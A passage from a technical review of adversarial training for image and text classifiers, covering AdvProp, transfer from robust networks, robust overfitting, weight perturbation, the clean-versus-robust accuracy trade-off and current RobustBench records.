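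Xie, Tan and colleagues trained EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks from the small B0 to the large B7, and tested them on ImageNet and three harder variants. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths and is scored by error, so lower is better. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that are difficult to classify. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each image but keeps the overall shapes.

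The results for B7 separate the effect of the mixed loss from the effect of the extra normalisation layers:

| Training of EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 59.4% | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| Mixed loss, shared normalisation | 85.1% | 56.0% | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| AdvProp | 85.2% | 52.9% | 44.7% | 26.6% |

The mixed loss alone accounted for 0.6 of the 0.7 points gained on ordinary ImageNet images, about half of the improvement on ImageNet-C, and less than half on ImageNet-A.

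Separate normalisation mattered much more in ResNets than in B7. In four ResNets with 50 to 200 layers, mixed training with shared normalisation lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. Size alone cannot explain why B7 worked without the extra normalisation layers, because even the 200-layer ResNet lost accuracy.

The best attack strength also depends on the network. B0 scored 77.3% without adversarial examples. AdvProp raised this to 77.6% with a single step at ε = 1/255, but lowered it to 77.1% with five steps at ε = 4/255. B7 did slightly better with the stronger attack. Xie and colleagues chose each network's attack strength using the same validation images on which they reported its accuracy, so the smallest gains may partly reflect that choice.

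The exact form of the attack mattered much less. Removing the projection step, which lets perturbations leave the ε-ball, gave 85.3% for B7.

Training needed clean images, but they could come after the adversarial ones rather than alongside them. Pure adversarial training reduced B3's accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. When Xie and colleagues trained on adversarial examples for 175 epochs and then switched to clean images, B3 reached 81.5%, and B7 reached 84.8%, slightly above its accuracy with standard training.

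AdvProp can improve accuracy on ordinary images through what its shared weights learn from adversarial examples, even when the network remains easy to fool. At test time it uses the clean set of layers, which had almost no robustness in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

### What the improvement costs

The standard version of AdvProp, with a five-step attack, needs about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* repeated the comparison on a 50-layer ResNet:

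| Training | Relative cost | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5% |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| AdvProp, one step | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3% |
| AdvProp, five steps, fewer epochs | 1 | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| AdvProp, one step, fewer epochs | 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4% |

With equal training compute, ordinary AdvProp did worse than standard training on both tests. The comparison did not include a standard network trained for three or seven times as long, so it cannot measure how much of the original gain came from the extra computation.

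Fast AdvProp keeps a small advantage without extra training compute by attacking only a fifth of the images and reusing gradients from the attack. Raising that share to half lowered accuracy to 75.4%, but it also left time for only 70 epochs instead of 87, so the drop does not show that a large adversarial share is harmful in itself.

Reusing gradients initially created a new form of label leaking. The network classified 88.0% of its adversarial training images correctly but only 73.3% of the clean ones, because batch normalisation passed information between images in the same minibatch. Shuffling the adversarial images across processors removed the leak and raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%.

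### Reusing a robust network for a new task

Transfer learning adapts a network trained on a large dataset to a smaller dataset. The method that needs the least compute keeps the network fixed and trains a linear classifier on its last layer of features. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Training only the linear classifier tests the features more directly, because fine-tuning can replace them.

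*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares standard networks with networks trained only on ℓ2-bounded adversarial examples. It tests both kinds of network on 12 image datasets. The table gives accuracy on six of them.

| New dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
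| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With fixed features, the robust networks scored higher on all 12 datasets, with a median gain of 2.7 points. The gains were far larger on the two CIFAR datasets than on the rest. With fine-tuning, the median gain fell to 0.7 points, and the standard networks were slightly ahead on Flowers and Pets. The best robust networks were also better starting points for object detection and for outlining individual objects.

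The robust networks transferred better despite being much less accurate on ImageNet. With one small architecture, the standard network scored 60.97% on ImageNet and 95.55% on CIFAR-10 after transfer, while the robust version, trained at ε = 3, scored 41.03% and 95.99%. When robustness was held fixed at ε = 3, architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better.

The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. A perturbation of size 3, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by about two of its 255 levels.

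Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how finely the classes differ. If two classes differ only in one pixel, and by less than ε, a robust network has learned to ignore the difference that separates them in the new task. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each original pixel over many new ones and makes the differences between classes coarser.

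To check this, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with ε much as it did for CIFAR on all the datasets. This is good evidence that resolution affects the best ε, though they do not treat it as conclusive. It also means that the gains in the table depend on tuning ε for each task, and standard training has no ε to tune.

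The advantage of robust networks in transfer accuracy grew with width, because accuracy levelled off or fell as standard networks became wider but kept rising for robust ones over the widths tested.

### Corruption, texture and shape

Robust networks seem to rely less on texture and more on shape. Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu found in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that robust networks lose less accuracy than standard ones when texture is distorted, and Salman and colleagues' robust networks beat standard ones on Stylized-ImageNet. This may be because a small perturbation can alter fine texture more easily than an object's outline.

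A preference for shape does not guarantee better accuracy on all kinds of unusual images. *Fast AdvProp* trained a 152-layer ResNet with five-step AdvProp for only 15 epochs, to match the compute used in standard training. Its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet was 13.2%, compared with 10.5% for the standard network. But its error on ImageNet-C was higher (59.6% against 52.3%), and its accuracy was lower on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions (36.2% against 40.5%).

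Insensitivity to texture also does not explain why robust features transfer well. Salman and colleagues tested networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a dataset designed to make networks ignore texture, and found that adversarially trained networks transferred better on every dataset they compared.

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy for corrupted images depends on the corruption. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that it improved CIFAR-10 accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur but lowered it under fog and reduced contrast. Noise and blur mainly affect fine detail, which adversarial training teaches a network to rely on less. Fog and low contrast change an image over large areas and can move pixel values much further than the perturbation budget used in training. An average over many corruptions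 can therefore hide a large loss on some of them.

### Perturbing word embeddings

Text classification is another case in which adversarial training improves clean accuracy. Words are discrete, so an attack cannot use a gradient step to change one slightly. Replacing a word can change the meaning of the sentence, and the original label may then no longer be right.

A language network first converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Adversarial training can perturb these numbers because they vary continuously. The perturbed embedding usually does not correspond to any actual word, so nobody could type it as an attack. This training is meant to regularise the network rather than defend it.

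Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced this approach in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They took one step along the ℓ2-normalised gradient and added the adversarial loss to the clean loss with equal weight. They also normalised the embeddings, because otherwise the network could make the perturbations insignificant by learning very large embeddings. On IMDB film reviews, the test error fell from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations helped less, so the direction of the perturbation mattered.

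Later methods applied the idea to fine-tuning large pre-trained language models. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several attack steps and trains on the weight gradients from all of them. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) keeps the clean label loss and penalises changes in the network's predictions under perturbation, much as TRADES does for images. It also improved results on GLUE, but the improvement can't be attributed to the perturbations alone, because the method also limits how far each update can change the network's predictions.

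### Recognising unfamiliar images

A classifier may also receive images of objects that belong to none of its classes. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag these images, often by measuring the network's confidence or how far each image's features lie from those of the training images.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 56 ImageNet networks. The networks shared a 50-layer architecture but were trained differently, one group with PGD. The test images came from eight datasets, ranging from objects similar to ImageNet classes to handwritten digits. For each combination of method, network and dataset, Krumpl and colleagues measured the probability that the method would score a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

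Among networks with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.19%, most of which were adversarially trained, the less accurate ones tended to be worse at recognising unfamiliar images. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38. Among networks more accurate than the standard one, the correlation was slightly negative.

Part of the problem may lie in the network's outputs rather than its features. Adversarial training shrinks the differences between class scores, which makes confidence a poorer guide. Detection performance varied steeply with accuracy for some confidence-based methods but modestly for two that measure distances between features. Krumpl and colleagues found no detection method that worked best with every kind of training, so anyone who reuses a robust network for detection has to choose a method that suits how the network was trained.

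## How well does robustness carry over to new data, and what does it cost?

A network can resist most attacks on its training images but fail against many attacks on new images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that an 18-layer network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs had 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images. In standard training, the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images stays below 10 points.

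### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that continuing pure adversarial training for too long often harms a network, which rarely happens with standard training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which lowers the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the adversarial loss on the training images kept decreasing.

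They called this robust overfitting. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, which destroys PGD robustness on the training images too.

The pattern appeared on all four datasets they tried. The final figures below average the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
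| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Early stopping largely explains why TRADES had looked so much better than PGD training. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES came from a checkpoint saved soon after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, it finished at 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its own best checkpoint and tested with the same network design and attack, reached 57.7%. Early stopping could also match the gains that several other methods had claimed over PGD training.

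Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy is improper because it can inflate the reported result, but here the difference was small. An 18-layer network reached 53.1% test accuracy when training stopped at peak accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

The usual remedies for overfitting did no better than stopping early. With penalties on the weights, final robust accuracy was at most 47.0%. Cutout, which masks part of each image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but also lowered the peak. Wider networks were more robust at both the best and the final checkpoint, but a gap remained between the two. Only extra data clearly helped. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by a standard classifier, the best checkpoint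 reached 59.8%.

### Perturbing the weights as well

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* links robust overfitting to the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. The paper measures this shape by moving a network's weights in a random direction and generating new adversarial examples against the shifted network at each point. Until the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, shifting the weights changed the adversarial loss little. After that, the loss rose more and more steeply with the shift as training continued, and the gap between training and test robustness widened. Earlier studies missed the connection because they reused adversarial examples generated against the unshifted network.

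The remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), adds a second attack to each update:

1. Run PGD on the minibatch to get adversarial examples.
2. Move the weights a short way in the direction that most raises the average loss on those examples. The change to each layer may be at most γ times the size of that layer's weights.
3. Compute the weight gradient at the shifted position.
4. Undo the shift and apply the update to the original weights.

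PGD finds a separate perturbation for every image, but one weight perturbation has to raise the loss on the whole minibatch. Computing the weight perturbation adds about 8% to training time.

On the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, AWP raised the best robust accuracy under PGD from 52.8% to 55.4%. It also raised the final checkpoint's robust accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7%, removing most of the decline late in training. On a wide network, AWP raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% with PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points with PGD training and rose by 0.7 points with TRADES.

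A correlation between flatter loss and a smaller gap between training and test robustness would be weak evidence that flatness reduces the gap, because many things change after epoch 100. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tests this more directly. Increasing the perturbation size γ made the loss flatter and the gap smaller, while random weight perturbations of the same size had almost no effect. However, the largest γ, which gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap, lowered robustness on both training and test images. Early stopping has a similar limitation, since it halts training when robust training accuracy is only about 60%.

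*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) also reaches a flatter loss, but uses a different method: it replaces the hard training labels with softened ones. Flatness here describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights rather than in the input, so it does not directly describe the decision boundary.

### Why does clean accuracy fall?

Changing α moves a network along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation for why this trade-off exists: the two goals inherently conflict, the training set is too small, or the training method optimizes the wrong objective.

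Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness and accuracy can truly conflict by constructing a distribution where they do. Suppose one feature equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another 100 features each have a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages these 100 features identifies the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.6 can reverse the sign of each one's mean, and the same classifier is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

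No amount of data removes this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in such a distribution, any classifier with clean error e has robust accuracy of at most e · p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong feature matches the label. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

Real images may not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues found that in common image datasets, images with different labels lie more than 2ε apart, so some function gives each image its correct label and gives the same label to every point within ε of it. This rules out a forced trade-off on the images in those datasets, but it doesn't prove that a person would give every image within ε of a dataset image the same label as that image.

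*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) models each class as a cloud of normally distributed points around its own centre. In this model, a single labelled example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as √d/log d, where d is the number of input values.

Robust accuracy can require more training data than clean accuracy. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each with a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weight vector has over 99.9% clean accuracy. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise nearly cancels when the classifier adds up the score. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε = 0.5 brings accuracy close to zero, because the effect of the attack depends on the absolute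 size of every weight, so the noise no longer cancels. Averaging ten examples removes enough noise to raise robust accuracy to about 99%.

This explains why robustness needs more data, but not why training for it would hurt clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that when data are scarce, even correctly labelled extra examples can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose the right output is the second of two inputs, and neither input varies in the training data. A method that prefers small weights gives both inputs a weight of zero. If we then add one correct example in which both inputs and the output are 1, the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5, so the model wrongly relies on the first input. If the inputs have variances of 10 and 1 at test time, the mean squared error rises from 1 to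 2.75. A few more examples with varied inputs would bring the weights to their correct values, 0 and 1.

The remaining view is that adversarial training pushes the boundary further from some images than robustness requires, or suppresses harmless changes in the output. The RobustBench leaderboard allows a rough check. Helper-based adversarial training, which adds artificial examples to stop margins from growing too large, reached 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy with an 18-layer network and a million generated images. Another method with the same type of network and number of generated images scored 83.53% and 56.66%. The helper-based method apparently gained about three points of clean accuracy without losing robustness, though the training recipes may differ in other ways.

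### Two recent attempts to ease the trade-off

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared how much successful and failed attacks change a network's scores. In a standard network tested with random noise, the scores changed more on the images it got wrong. After PGD training, however, successful attacks changed the scores less than failed ones. They conclude that the network has already learned too much consistency on the hard images and that the boundary lies too close to those images.

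The measurement fits that account, but it also has a simpler explanation. An image close to the boundary needs only a small change in its scores to cross it, so successful attacks would tend to involve small changes, whether or not training pressure for consistency put the boundary there.

Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty to the loss on adversarial examples. With z for the network's scores and x_mid for the point halfway between the clean image x and its adversarial version x_adv, the penalty is the mean squared difference between

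2 · [z(x_mid) − z(x)] and 2 · [z(x_adv) − z(x_mid)]

If the correct class's score falls from 4 to 2 under attack, the penalty is lowest when the score is 3 halfway between the clean and attacked images. RPAT therefore encourages scores to change at a steady rate along that line, but doesn't require them to stay constant. This is smoothness in the sense of low curvature, measured along one line per image.

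In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduced the training perturbation on correctly classified images that an attack could make the network misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget. This hardly changed the network's robustness, and a moderate reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on all the other correctly classified images greatly reduced robustness. The fragile images are probably a small minority, which could explain part of the difference.

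RAAT uses weaker perturbations on the fragile images and adds a consistency term. For this term, it makes two randomly altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or flipping, and attacks both. The term encourages the network's prediction on the average of the two attacked copies to match the average of its predictions on the two unattacked copies.

Both papers report the same baselines for an 18-layer network at ε = 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

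| Dataset and baseline | Baseline | With RPAT | With RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.20% / 48.00% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93% / 46.70% | 75.44% / 47.03% | 79.70% / 47.50% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.22% / 24.88% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 46.32% / 17.07% | 47.68% / 17.77% | 46.77% / 17.88% |

The MART row uses a variant of RAAT with a MART-style loss. Most entries improve on both measures, which changing α alone would not achieve, but the gains are at most two points. RPAT lowered MART's clean accuracy by 2.5 points and slightly lowered AutoAttack accuracy with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

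The gains also shrink when the baseline is stronger. Added to ReBAT, a method that already averages the weights over training, RPAT raised a wide CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and its robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. On a wide network with plain PGD training, RAAT raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Simple weight averaging produced a larger robust gain over the PGD baseline than either new method in the table. Wang and Liu list PGD training with averaged weights at 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy on a closely related 18-layer network.

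### What extra data and larger networks bought

More data has improved both clean and robust accuracy far more than changes to the loss have. The RobustBench results below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times the standard width.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
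| WideResNet-70-16 | Real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The methods vary from row to row, so data doesn't account for all of the 13.6-point difference between the first and fifth rows. But clean accuracy also rose by 8 points over the same rows, which is hard to explain if the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes mainly from a conflict inherent in the images. Larger networks were also more robust. With 100 million generated images and methods from one paper, robust accuracy was 58.50% for an 18-layer network, 63.38% for a 28-layer wide network, and 66.10% for the 70-layer network.

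Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using TRADES, and fitted the test loss with

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that remains however large both become. In one version of the law, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images, which the researchers measured by FID.

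The fit suggested that the previous best network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Scaling up further gave the 73.71% in the table.

The same law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network used. This estimate is a very long extrapolation, and a better training method or architecture would change it.

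To see what the last 10% consists of, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network misclassified. The researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of those cases, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The people's average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming they would get all the remaining images right.

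An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change an image enough that a person would no longer give it the original label. On such images, the min-max problem still trains the network to keep that label, so robustness conflicts with correct labelling in a way that more data cannot fix. The study was small, and its labellers were familiar with the project. But if its estimate is roughly right, these invalid images make up 7% of the test set and explain only part of the network's 26% robust error. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy to 79.49%.

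In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on the mix of original and generated training images. They trained vision transformers with TRADES on CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated ones. With only the original images, a medium-sized transformer reached 77.16% accuracy on clean images and 56.85% under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training images were generated, clean accuracy rose to 94.40% and accuracy under PGD to 73.77%. Training on only generated images worked nearly as well.

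With that much data, the strength of the TRADES penalty also mattered less. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and AutoAttack accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, by contrast, a larger β had improved robustness while lowering clean accuracy.

### Current records

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was Bartoldson and colleagues' network, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model is the AutoAttack result for MeanSparse, a modified version of this network. An attack adapted to MeanSparse's extra operation lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%, and it ranks below the original network because RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under the strongest known attack.

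Wu and colleagues' largest transformer, which is not on the leaderboard, scored higher, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack after 10,000 epochs of training. The leaderboard's standard WideResNet has a lower clean accuracy of 94.78%, but it was trained for less time and without the generated images the transformer used. The MeanSparse case is a reason to treat an AutoAttack score as provisional until someone has tried an adaptive attack.

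CIFAR-100 remains much harder. RobustBench lists 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy for its leading entry, while the largest transformer reached 82.45% and 44.07%. Transformers lead the rankings on ImageNet, where the adversarially trained Swin-L network discussed earlier reached 59.6% robust accuracy with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that used for CIFAR.

### Outside the trained budget and norm

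All these records are for one norm and one attack budget, and robustness can drop steeply under other norms or larger budgets. For example, doubling the attack budget cut the robust accuracy of one of Durgule's clothing classifiers from 73% to 8%.

Changing the norm can be as damaging, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls have different shapes. A CIFAR-10 network that resists every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 perturbations only up to a length of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A longer perturbation could change a single value by more than 8/255. Conversely, a network that resists every ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to resist ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 2.3/255. Trained networks may do better than these guarantees, but the training loss doesn't require them to.

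A probabilistic objective relaxes the demand in a different way. It draws the perturbation δ at random from a chosen distribution and asks that

P(the network misclassifies x + δ) ≤ ρ

for some tolerated failure rate ρ. With ρ = 1%, training could minimise the 99th percentile of the loss over the ball instead of its maximum. Rare bad points then no longer dictate where the boundary goes, which may preserve clean accuracy.

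The probabilistic objective gives much weaker protection against an attacker. Random noise hardly changes the score of the 3,072-input linear classifier from the first section, so a random failure is practically impossible, but the worst perturbation in the same box flips the prediction. The objective suits sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody chooses, if the assumed distribution resembles the real one.
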